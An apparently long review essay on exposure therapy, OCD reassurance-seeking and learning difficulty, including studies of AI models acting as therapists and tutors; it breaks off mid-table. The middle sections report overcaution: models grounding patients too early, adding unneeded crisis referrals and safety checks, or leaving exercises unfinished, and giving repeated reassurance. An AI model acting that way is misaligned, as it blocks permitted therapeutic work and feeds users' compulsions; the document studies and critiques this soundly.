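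Practical obstacles such as short appointments explain part of the gap, and therapists' beliefs may explain more. Brett Deacon, Nicholas Farrell and colleagues developed a 21-item questionnaire, the Therapist Beliefs about Exposure Scale, and tested it with 637 practitioners. The items cover the fear that exposure is unsafe, intolerable or unethical. *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy* quotes one of them: "most clients have difficulty tolerating the distress exposure therapy evokes". Scores run from 0 to 84, and higher scores mean stronger reservations.

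In 2013, Farrell, Deacon and colleagues tested whether such beliefs change what therapists do. They randomly assigned 53 people to read information that made exposure seem either dangerous or safe. Each participant then acted as therapist for someone playing a client with contamination fears. Those who read the negative information drew up less ambitious exposure ladders, chose easier tasks and tried harder to keep the client's anxiety down. The participants were not treating real patients, but because the researchers assigned the information at random, the study is better evidence of cause than a survey would be.

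A cautious therapist may therefore remove much of what makes exposure useful. They might stop when the client looks upset, teach slow breathing throughout, or stay close enough for the client to feel protected. *Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders* describes a scale that counts imagining a feared situation instead of facing it as another of these therapist safety behaviours. However, Foa and Kozak describe people with checking rituals who kept their gains better when they had both imagined the feared disaster and faced the real situation. But a child who could safely pet a calm dog will probably learn less from imagining one than from petting it.

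*Exposure to exposure* applies the same model of anxiety to therapists as to their patients. A therapist who expects a client to fall apart ends the exercise early, feels relieved, and never learns whether the client would have coped. The protocol therefore uses exposure to train therapists. A trainee who fears that a client will panic and walk out can state that prediction, run the session as planned, and check whether it came true.

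## How AI systems behave during exposure

Language models can hold back much as these therapists do. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on *prolonged exposure*, a treatment for PTSD. In its central exercise, the patient describes the traumatic memory aloud as if it were happening now. The therapist says little, asks for distress ratings and helps the patient stay with the memory.

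### Four models in the therapist's chair

The test used 250 moments from synthetic therapy conversations about 20 kinds of trauma, and each model wrote the therapist's next reply. GPT-5.4 had sorted the moments by severity, from "routine" to "imminent risk", a label meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Three models, including GPT-5.4, then scored every reply from 0 to 1 on six criteria. These included whether the reply acknowledged the patient's distress and its therapeutic appropriateness, meaning how well it matched what a therapist following the treatment would say.

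| Model | Appropriateness: routine (12 moments) | Distress (57) | Crisis-adjacent (175) | Imminent risk (6) | Acknowledgement at imminent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Three of the models scored almost perfectly on acknowledging the patient's feelings across the whole test, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.91. But at the highest severity, appropriateness scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for every model except Sonnet, so a developer who measured only warmth would have missed most of the problem.

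The most common failure was *grounding* the patient (drawing their attention from the memory back to the present) too early. In one example, a patient reliving a car crash rates their distress at 8 out of 10. The reference reply is only a request for another rating. Qwen told the patient that they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. About 34 to 42% of the replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini contained the words "you are safe".

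Models also brought up crisis lines or emergency services where the judges thought them out of place. The judges flagged 274 such cases, including 139 from Gemini and 2 from Sonnet. Gemini sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a current emergency. When a patient recalled being held hostage and hearing sirens, it told them to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

Suhas and colleagues then gave the models 146 exercises in *cognitive restructuring*, in which a client learns to question an unhelpful thought and form a more balanced one. All four did well, scoring 0.93 to 0.96 overall. The researchers then added a mention of self-harm or similar distress to 29 ordinary problems, such as trouble with housework or sleep. GPT-OSS-20B left more of these exercises unfinished, and its completeness score fell from 0.92 to 0.71. Sonnet usually finished the exercise but often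 added a safety check, so its score for avoiding unnecessary safety messages fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Qwen and Gemini barely changed.

Marking Sonnet down for this seems wrong. If a client says they have been thinking about hurting themselves, a therapist should ask about it, even if the session was supposed to be about housework.

### Did safety training cause the failures?

Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, the part of preference training that rewards a model for avoiding harm. They argue that it teaches models to soothe distress and point people to help, which is useful in most conversations but disrupts exposure. This is plausible, but their study cannot establish it. Sonnet did best even though it has also had safety training. The study compared four finished models that differ in size, developer and training data, and it did not include a version of any model without safety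 training.

Some of the results also fit the explanation poorly. If safety training caused a general tendency to interrupt therapy, Qwen and Gemini should have done badly in both treatments. They did badly in prolonged exposure but were almost unaffected in cognitive restructuring. Suhas and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as matching. Saying "you are safe" doesn't explain the low scores either. GPT-OSS-20B used the phrase in only 1.6% of its replies and scored worst, while Sonnet used it in about a third and scored best.

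The models' instructions may explain part of the difference. For cognitive restructuring, the researchers told the models to stay in the therapist's role and not to mention crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger. They do not report their instructions for the exposure test. A model without similar instructions might answer as it would in an ordinary supportive chat.

*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) classifies what therapists and models do in a session into ten "moves", such as asking a question, challenging a belief or teaching a skill. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, a digital health company. Models asked far more questions than human therapists did, and their behaviour depended heavily on whether they were continuing a human therapist's session or leading one from the start. Making each model choose a move before replying roughly halved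 the gap between models and therapists, with no further training. Merely describing the moves in the instructions had little effect. The researchers did not judge whether the human pattern was better or study exposure specifically, but their results show that a model's behaviour as a therapist can change a good deal while its safety training stays the same.

The large drop in scores at "imminent risk" is based on six moments. With three judges, each model received 18 judgements, so a score of 0.33 could mean 6 favourable verdicts. The article also gives Sonnet two different scores, 0.72 and 0.33, for what should be the same six moments. The label is doubtful too, because GPT-5.4 classed the hostage memory as imminent risk although the patient was describing a past event. It may have made the same mistake in sorting the moments that Gemini made in answering them. The 175 crisis-adjacent moments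 are better evidence. On those, the three weaker models scored 0.48 to 0.62 and Sonnet scored 0.90.

No clinician rated the replies, and the model judges disagreed about what was appropriate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52, and GPT-5.4 gave an average of 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus rejected a reply that GPT-5.4 approved. Suhas and colleagues think Opus took the exposure exercise into account, while GPT-5.4 scored the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. They may be right, but a panel of trauma therapists would have to confirm it. The three judges agreed on whether a reply gave false reassurance no more often than expected by chance.

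The word "harmful" in the title goes further than the data, because the study had no patients whose symptoms could get worse. The harm is inferred from the theory that soothing interrupts learning, and the studies of relaxation and distraction in the previous section give mixed evidence for that theory. The study is reasonable evidence that some models interrupt exposure when they play the therapist, but weak evidence about why. A better test would give identical instructions to the same model before and after safety training, and have therapists rate the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

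### When no therapist is present

There is a good case for a general chatbot doing what the judges penalised. Suppose someone types that a car has stopped spinning and they cannot move. They could be practising a therapy exercise, having a flashback alone, or sitting in a wrecked car. Calming them and mentioning emergency services would spoil one exercise if they are practising, but they could die if the crash is real and the chatbot asks for a distress rating instead.

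Prolonged exposure also depends on a therapist having assessed the patient, explained the exercise, obtained consent and planned for overwhelming distress. A chatbot has usually done none of this, and someone who has a flashback at home has not agreed to an exposure exercise. Even within prolonged exposure, therapists sometimes use grounding to return an overwhelmed patient's attention to the room, so it is not always a mistake.

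Many users have no clinical oversight. *Psychiatry's Blind Spot*, by Vinh, Goodman and Sherrill, describes people turning to general-purpose chatbots for comfort and coping when human help is unavailable. Sherrill also worked on the evaluation that criticises models for soothing patients. The two positions are compatible, since an unsupervised user might need calming that would be unhelpful in a treatment session.

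A coach has less reason to calm a user who has explained the situation. A message like "my therapist asked me to record this memory and listen to it for 30 minutes, and I'm at minute ten" removes much of the ambiguity. If a message is unclear, the coach can ask, "Is this happening now, or are you remembering it?" This question takes a few seconds and would have prevented Gemini's mistake with the hostage memory.

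Models respond to cues about who is asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models the same 19 psychiatric cases, worded as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models answered clinicians as colleagues and gave everyone else hedged, simpler advice. The versions differed in more than the writer's role, because the clinicians' versions named the diagnosis and the patients' versions contained spelling mistakes. Still, a model that handles exposure well when a therapist describes it may not do so when the patient does.

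### Reassurance without a natural limit

Calming people is hardest to justify in OCD. The disorder combines *obsessions*, which are unwanted thoughts, images or urges that keep returning, with *compulsions*, which are things a person does to relieve the distress. Asking "are you sure I didn't hurt anyone?" can be a compulsion, just as washing can. The relief from reassurance fades, as it does after washing, and over time the person may need more reassurance to feel relieved.

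Clinicians call it *accommodation* when relatives answer such questions or help with rituals. It is usually kind but tends to make OCD worse. Relatives do, however, get tired, go to bed or say that they have already answered. In *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, a letter from December 2025, the psychiatrists Friars and Flynn point out that a chatbot gives none of these signals to stop. It is available all night, stays polite and adapts each answer to the latest version of the question.

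A chatbot's ability to tailor its answers may matter most. A web page about door handles is the same on every visit, so a person can always object that it doesn't cover their case. If they tell a chatbot that the handle was damp, or that they have a small cut on one finger, they get a new answer about damp handles or cuts, which their next doubt can then undermine.

Privacy may also make chatbots attractive, since someone too embarrassed to keep asking a partner for reassurance can ask a chatbot without anyone noticing. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD* (2026) describes a study in which people were more likely to seek reassurance online when they felt ashamed or feared judgement. Its examples include finding creative ways to ask ChatGPT whether one might have spread a virus.

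### What users report and how models respond

Most of the evidence that this happens comes from users and clinicians. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford University, told Stephanie Hepburn in an interview that he had increasingly seen patients whose use of general chatbots seemed to reinforce their anxiety. The case report *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one person whose repeated use went well beyond convenience. These accounts show that the pattern exists, but clinicians mostly see people for whom something has gone wrong.

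*Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* (Occhino-Moede, Sulivan-Pascual and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. Participants said search engines, social media and language models fed their fears and made it easier to check and seek reassurance. The interviews took place in 2024 and covered technology in general, so they provide fairly little evidence about chatbots specifically.

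*Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2026) uses the same 24 interviews to examine attitudes to AI in treatment. Most participants could accept AI as an aid to a clinician but not as a replacement. One suggested using it to write scripts for exposure exercises. Some valued human therapists partly for their reassurance, including one who liked hearing from an expert during a flare-up that a thought didn't mean they were insane. People may therefore think a coach is worse if it withholds reassurance, even if doing so helps them more.

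*Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum for OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI, such as seeking reassurance, confessing or asking it to make decisions. One poster's friends apparently thought the poster was getting better, because the questions now went to ChatGPT instead of to them. This is worrying because the people most likely to suggest treatment might see an improvement that hasn't happened.

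The posts described mixed experiences. One person said AI reassurance always helped them out of a spiral, and another reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Barkhuff searched for posts that mentioned AI and was the only person to categorise them, so the figure of 31 cannot show how common the problem is among people with OCD.

For a bachelor's thesis, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, Wang (2026) turned 360 Reddit posts in which people sought reassurance into prompts and sent each one to four models. The posts covered health fears, relationships, careers and guilt, so many of the writers may not have had OCD. GPT-5.4 then labelled the replies.

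| What the reply did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave more certainty than was justified | 82% | 68% | 98% | 96% |
| Told the user what to conclude or do | 78% | 61% | 99% | 93% |
| Kept the discussion going | 91% | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Pointed out the reassurance-seeking | 20% | 38% | 19% | 23% |

Qwen and Gemma tended to settle the question immediately. Replies from GPT-5.4 and Sonnet expressed more uncertainty but often invited the user to continue, which could also prolong the search for certainty. Only a minority of each model's replies mentioned this pattern of seeking certainty.

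These percentages probably overstate the harm. GPT-5.4 graded its own replies along with those of competing models. One reply it labelled excessively certain was that worrying about ALS, a fatal nerve disease, cannot cause it. That is true, and someone asking for the first time should hear it. Each test also consisted of a single message, whereas reassurance usually does harm through repetition. A better test would repeat the same question ten times in slightly different words and compare the tenth answer with the first.

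In *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) looked at a related problem, health answers that are too cautious for people with anxiety or OCD. They argue that suggesting an unnecessary doctor's visit, or telling someone to watch for symptoms of a very unlikely illness, can feed compulsive checking. In August 2025 they put 21 questions to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. The questions drew on the concerns of two team members with current or past OCD. In one, doctors had already found the user's chest pain harmless more than 20 times.

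The study is useful mainly for its examples. One of the question writers also labelled the answers, without being shown which model had produced each one. A second rater checked only ten answers. Average agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two of the most important labels scored much lower, with 0.09 for encouraging symptom checks and 0 for reinforcing "what if" thinking. The questions tested only for excessive caution, so a model that dismissed every symptom could have done well. But a user whose chest pain doctors have cleared 20 times may still develop a new kind of pain.

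Guo and colleagues also treat direct reassurance, such as "You don't need to worry about this," as neutral, whereas Wang would count it as reinforcing the problem if the certainty is unjustified. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a sentence that informs the user the first time can become accommodation when it is repeated.

### Automated coaches in virtual reality

Software can guide exposure well under some conditions. In a trial published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2018, Daniel Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 100 adults with a fear of heights to automated virtual-reality treatment or usual care, which generally meant no treatment. An animated coach asked people what they feared would happen, then took them up a virtual ten-storey building to test whether it did. At each level they did tasks near the edge, such as rescuing a cat from a tree. The coach encouraged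 them to drop their safety behaviours and asked afterwards what they had learned.

The treatment consisted of about six half-hour sessions over two weeks, and 44 of the 49 people assigned to it completed it. Their scores on a fear questionnaire running from 16 to 80 fell by an average of 24.5 points, compared with 1.2 in the other group. The difference remained two weeks later. This is a very large effect, though participants knew which group they were in and the other group received almost no treatment. A trial against a human therapist would probably show a much smaller difference, if any.

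A smartphone version has also worked without a therapist. In 2019, Donker and colleagues tested an app with a cheap cardboard viewer in 193 people with a fear of heights. After three months, those given the app were much less afraid than those on a waiting list.

Results were more modest for people with more serious illness. The gameChange trial, published by Freeman and colleagues in 2022, included 346 patients with psychosis who found it hard to leave home or enter everyday places. Half received automated virtual-reality treatment plus their usual care. They practised in a virtual street, bus, café, shop, pub and doctor's waiting room, with a mental health worker beside them.

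After six weeks, the treated group could do about half an activity more, out of eight, than the other group. Their distress was about 4 points lower on an 80-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and by six months they had disappeared in the group as a whole. Patients with the most severe avoidance gained more. A supervised automated coach may be worthwhile for them, but a company could not fairly cite the fear-of-heights results to promise similar gains.

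These coaches had three advantages over a general chatbot. The researchers had screened the participants, nobody could fall from a virtual ledge, and the coach followed a script that psychologists had written. A frightened user could take off the headset but could not persuade the coach to spend twenty minutes reassuring them.

There is less evidence for language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a 2025 review, found only 13 relevant articles, most of them analyses of existing text. The most relevant large trial tested Therabot, a generative chatbot built for therapy, in 210 adults. Heinz and colleagues reported in 2025 that symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell more among its users than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and the trial tested a broad mix of therapeutic conversation, so it cannot show whether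 a language model can guide someone through exposure.

### Three replies to the same message

For example, the person with contamination fears has told their AI coach about the therapist's plan: an hour without washing, a short email to a friend at the half-hour mark, and no reassurance. Ten minutes in, they write, "It's at 85. Just tell me I won't get ill from this and I'll stay."

| Kind of reply | What the coach might write |
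|---|---|
| Reassures | "You'll be fine. The chance of catching anything from a door handle is tiny. Take some slow breaths, and if it gets too much, a quick wash won't undo your progress." |
| Pushes | "No washing. You promised an hour, and if you leave now the fear wins. Don't let yourself down." |
| Supports and checks | "85 is hard, and you're still there. You asked me not to answer whether you'll get ill, so I'll leave that one. Has anything happened that wasn't part of the plan? If not, you predicted you'd lose control, and the email will test that. You can stop whenever you choose." |

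The reassuring reply is probably correct about the germs, and many users would prefer it. But the reassurance would act as a safety behaviour, and the reply also offers washing as a way to escape the discomfort.

The pushing reply follows the therapist's plan on washing but describes stopping as a personal failure. Someone whose hand had started to burn from a cleaning chemical might be too ashamed to say so. The reply also treats the hour as a test of character, though the purpose of the hour is to find out whether the person loses control.

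In the third reply, the coach asks one general question about danger. A list of symptoms would encourage the person to keep checking their skin and stomach for the next fifty minutes. If they answer that their palm is red and stinging, the exercise ends and they should rinse it under running water. If they just feel awful or rephrase their question about illness, the coach can return to the email.

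This reply depends on an agreement that the person made while calm. Sheppard Pratt, an American mental health provider, suggests that people with OCD give a chatbot a standing instruction not to offer reassurance, certainty or probability estimates. The instruction is easy to set up, but someone at a distress level of 85 can also easily delete it or open a different chatbot. A therapist can help by agreeing the wording with the person in advance and asking at the next session whether they kept to it.

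Without such an agreement, the third reply would be odd and perhaps unkind. If a stranger asks whether people can get ill from a toilet door handle, the coach should say that it is possible but unlikely, and that ordinary handwashing is enough. If they ask again five minutes later because the handle was damp, and then again because they have a cut on one finger, the coach can mention the pattern and ask whether the earlier answers helped for long.

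## Difficulty in learning

A student who asks an AI coach for the answer is like a person who wants reassurance after touching a toilet door. The answer brings immediate relief, but the student might have learned more by working on the problem a little longer. It is also common for students to struggle too long, and some spend an hour on a problem and learn nothing.

### Why easy studying feels effective

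The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, of the University of California, Los Angeles, study *desirable difficulties*, conditions that make practice harder but improve later recall. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, list four:

- *Spacing*: spreading study over several days instead of cramming it into one.
- *Retrieval practice*: recalling the material from memory, as in a self-test, instead of rereading it.
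- *Interleaving*: mixing different types of problem instead of finishing one type before starting the next.
- *Variation*: changing the conditions of practice instead of keeping them constant.

The Bjorks explain these effects by giving each memory two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing and connected it to other knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind now. The address of a shop you visited for the first time this morning has high retrieval strength and almost no storage strength. The name of a childhood friend may be hard to recall even though its storage strength is high. According to the theory, recalling something adds more storage strength when it has become harder to recall. A student who repeats a formula ten times in ten minutes therefore gains little from the tenth repetition, and would gain more by recalling it with some effort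 next week.

Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested interleaving with 787 seventh-graders in 54 mathematics classes. For four months, some classes did worksheets that mixed several types of problem, while others mostly did one type at a time. All the classes then did a mixed review and, a month later, took an unannounced test. The students who had done more mixed practice scored 61% and the others 38%, a difference of 0.83 standard deviations, according to IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education. The What Works Clearinghouse, the government's review service, found that the trial met its standards without reservations (*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, 2020).

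Mixed practice (interleaving) probably helps because students have to choose a method. On a worksheet about one method, they know which method to use before they read the question, but on an exam they don't. The benefit at other schools will probably be smaller than 23 percentage points. Mixed worksheets can take longer, so extra time may explain part of the difference. Work reported in 2026 on introducing interleaving in ordinary schools also found an effect of only 0.18 standard deviations.

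Students often cannot tell which practice has helped them. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned categories better by interleaving them, yet still believed that studying one category at a time had worked better. The researchers then told them that the easier method feels deceptively good and that 90% of people learn more from interleaving. Most participants kept their belief, apparently because they thought they were in the other 10%. A coach that chose study methods by asking students what had worked would often choose the wrong ones.

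Bjork and Bjork say that desirable difficulties become undesirable when the learner lacks the background knowledge or skill to respond to them. For example, trying to recall a chapter will help someone who understood it last week, but someone who never understood it will have little to recall.

### Attempting a problem before the lesson

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has students attempt problems they almost certainly cannot solve yet, about ideas nobody has taught them. In this approach, called *productive failure*, a teacher then compares their attempts and explains the standard solution. The early attempts are supposed to show students what they already know, where it falls short, and what the standard solution has to achieve.

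*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study of 133 ninth-graders in Singapore. Students saw how many goals three footballers had scored in each of 20 seasons and had to invent a formula to measure each player's consistency. All three averaged 14 goals a season, with a low of 9 and a high of 19, so neither the average nor the range could distinguish them. The usual answer is the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from the average. It is about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 for the three players.

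One reasonable wrong answer is to average the change from each season to the next. The second player then looks almost as erratic as the third, with average changes of 4.4 and 4.8 goals, because the second player's scores alternate between fairly high and fairly low. A student who has tried this is ready to understand why the standard deviation ignores the order of the seasons.

Groups of students produced about six solutions each in forty minutes, and none found the standard deviation. After the teacher explained it, these students did better on questions about the concept, and on problems that extended it, than classes that had received the explanation first. Students who solved problems first and those who heard the explanation first could calculate a standard deviation equally well. The same teacher taught all the classes, but the researchers compared existing classes rather than assigning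 individual students at random.

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons of the two sequences, with more than 12,000 participants. Trying problems before instruction improved conceptual understanding and transfer to new problems by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). The effect reached 0.58 in studies that followed Kapur's design most closely. The difference was close to zero for procedures such as calculation (−0.03, interval −0.20 to 0.15). The results favoured instruction first among pupils in grades two to five.

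The average of 0.36 is more reliable than some of the claims based on it. Researchers usually tested students soon after a few lessons, on exactly the topic of those lessons, which tends to produce larger effects than the broad exams used to judge teachers. This weakens Kapur and Roll's claim that the largest effect is about three times what a good teacher achieves in a year. Sinha and Kapur estimated a "true" effect of 0.87 after allowing for publication bias, but their method uses only the statistically significant results, so it describes the successful comparisons better than the whole set. They found the studies largely by searching for articles that cited Kapur's own papers, which is another reason to want independent tests.

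A chatbot that refuses to give the answer and never explains it does not provide productive failure. Kapur's students received a full explanation after their attempts, and Kapur and Roll stress that the early struggle works only when instruction follows.

### When to show the solution

Psychologist John Sweller's *cognitive load theory* supports explaining a method first. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a method may have little capacity left to learn it. A *worked example*, a problem with every step of the solution written out, removes the need to search.

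*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples improved math performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations. Surprisingly, examples helped less when students also had to explain the steps to themselves. Many AI tutors ask "why?" after every line, but this result suggests they should ask it sparingly. Correct examples also worked better than incorrect ones or a mixture.

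How much guidance helps depends on what the student already knows. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support, while those with more knowledge learned about 0.4 standard deviations more with less support. For an experienced student, a step-by-step explanation mostly repeats familiar material.

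The two camps disagree partly because they have tested different things. Kapur argues that many studies compared worked examples with a weak alternative, unguided problem-solving with no lesson afterward. Critics of productive failure reply that some of its studies used different materials or teachers for the two groups. In *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction*, Chen and Kalyuga (2020) suggest that whether problem-solving or instruction should come first depends partly on how many parts of the material a student has to consider at once.

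*Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?* (He, Fiorella and Lemons, 2025) studied two groups of American undergraduates learning the same material on chemical interactions. Within each group, students were randomly assigned to attempt problems either before or after watching instructional videos.

| Students | Problem first (score out of 24) | Instruction first (score out of 24) |
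|---|---|---|
| 367 in introductory biology | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 138 in biochemistry, who knew more | 9.5 | 10.7 |

These scores are for problems similar to the ones students had practised. On less similar problems, the order made no significant difference. Cognitive load theory predicts that the biology students, who knew less, would have more need of instruction first, but they did better when it came after problem-solving. Productive failure should have helped both groups, yet the biochemistry students did worse with it. He and colleagues point out that the biochemistry students were still beginners at this kind of problem. That would make their result consistent with cognitive load theory, but it would not explain the biology students' result. Prior knowledge did not explain who benefited within either group. A coach therefore cannot choose the right order based only on how much a student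 knows.

The evidence still supports some rough preferences. Having the student try a problem first is most promising when the aim is to understand a new idea, the student is in secondary school or older and can make some progress, and an explanation will follow. Starting with a worked example is better when the student is young, lacks the basics, or faces many unfamiliar parts at once. Students have little to gain from a long struggle with a routine procedure, such as rearranging an equation.

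### Struggle that has stopped helping

Tutoring programs often keep giving a student problems until they master a skill, but some students never do. In 2013, Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this *wheel-spinning*, after a car whose wheels turn in snow without moving it. They defined it as failing to master a skill after ten problems. Mastery usually means three correct answers in a row.

One study found wheel-spinning, where a student keeps practising a skill without mastering it, in about 31% of cases in Cognitive Algebra Tutor and 38% in ASSISTments, a free American homework platform. A case is one student practising one skill, so the figures do not mean that a third of students were stuck on everything.

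Ten problems is a convenient cut-off, and some students would succeed on the eleventh. Students can also meet the mastery rule too easily. A student who has a 50% chance of getting each problem right, and never improves, still has about a 51% chance of getting three in a row right within ten problems. A tutor should therefore check the skill again a few days later.

Models trained on ASSISTments data can begin to distinguish wheel-spinning from productive persistence after three problems, although they are more accurate after nine. They use the student's right and wrong answers, requests for hints, and time spent on the skill. Some wheel-spinning students repeatedly use the final hint, which gives the answer, and others do problems on the same skill in quick succession.

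Some students have difficulty because they have not learned the basics. EdSurge's *Persistence Is Not Always Productive* (2019) warns that students who have not understood an earlier concept may repeat a mistake until it becomes a habit. They may also become less willing to persist because their effort has not helped. Telling these students to keep trying is harmful, even if the tutor says it kindly.

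Feelings may provide an earlier clue. Sidney D'Mello and Arthur Graesser proposed in 2012 that students become confused when they reach an impasse. Students who resolve it return to concentrating, while those who cannot become frustrated and eventually bored, and a bored student may well quit. To test this, they had people review recordings of their own sessions with a computer tutor and say how they had felt at about 110 points. Confusion alternated with concentration and with frustration, as the model predicts.

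Confusion can help people learn when they resolve it. Lee and colleagues reported in 2011 that beginning programmers who stayed confused for long periods had lower exam scores, while those who became confused and then resolved it scored higher than those who had never been confused. The study was observational, so the students who resolved their confusion may already have been better programmers. In a 2014 experiment by D'Mello and colleagues, two animated characters sometimes contradicted each other about a scientific study. The contradictions improved learning only among the people they confused.

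The progression from confusion to frustration to boredom is less certain. In 2021, Karumbaiah and colleagues showed that several earlier studies had used a key statistic incorrectly. When they reanalysed ten datasets, the results did not match D'Mello and Graesser's model. A coach should therefore not assume that a frustrated student is about to quit, or that a calm one is learning. The coach can learn more by asking, "What have you tried, and what will you try next?" A confused student can continue if they have a new idea, but needs help if they plan to repeat their last attempt.

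### What AI help does to practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two chatbots in mathematics classes. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without notes or AI.

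During practice, some students had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and a third group had only their books and notes.

| Help during practice | Practice scores compared with no AI | Exam scores compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

The percentages are relative, so if the students without AI had averaged 50 marks on the exam, the ordinary chatbot group would have averaged about 41 or 42. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

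Giving hints seems to have prevented most of the harm, but the trial did not test hints alone. The researchers also gave the tutor correct solutions and common student mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot got many of the problems wrong. Students who used the tutor scored more than twice as high in practice but showed no clear gain on the exam, so a school that judged the tutor by homework scores would have greatly overestimated how much students learned from it.

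Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, but correct answers do not remove the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults access to GPT-5 together with the correct solutions, so participants could get a solution just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, participants lost access to the assistant without warning and had three more problems to solve alone, any of which they could skip without penalty.

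| Trial (people analysed) | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. The second trial used a pretest without AI instead. The gap in correct answers was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first trial, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

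The trials therefore provide stronger evidence that participants performed worse than that they persisted less. Skipping is also a weak measure of persistence in a short online task, because participants were paid the same whether or not they tried. Nobody in these trials had a reason to care about fractions, unlike a student with an exam next month. The effects may also be brief, since participants were tested immediately after losing access to the AI.

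How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group. Those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the people who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning. To test whether the kind of help caused the difference, an experiment would have to randomly assign people to receive hints or answers.

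Two trials from 2025 tested tutors that resemble the study modes in commercial chatbots. Kestin and colleagues split Harvard physics students into two groups. For the first topic, one group used an AI tutor at home while the other attended an active-learning class, and the groups swapped for the second topic. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, and in less time. The researchers had carefully written the tutor's explanations in advance, and they tested students immediately after each lesson.

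The other trial used LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked each message before a pupil saw it. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved the first problem on the next topic 66% of the time, compared with 61% for pupils helped by a human tutor alone. The trial was exploratory, and because tutors supervised the model, it cannot show how the model would perform without them.

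These results show that an AI tutor can teach well when researchers control its instructions. They are weaker evidence about a study mode that students can switch off when its hints annoy them. According to FutureEd, an education policy group, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use its model Claude to get answers. To test a study mode fairly, researchers would have to leave the answer mode available, count how often students used it, and give an exam a few weeks later.

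### A student stuck on an equation

Suppose a 14-year-old wants to learn how to solve 5 − 2(x − 3) = 3x + 1. If they only needed the answer to check a finished worksheet, the tutor could just give it.

The student expands −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6 and gets x = −0.4. When they substitute this into the equation, the left side is 11.8 and the right side is −0.2, so the solution is wrong. They ask for the answer.

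| What the student does next | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Starts checking each line | Waits |
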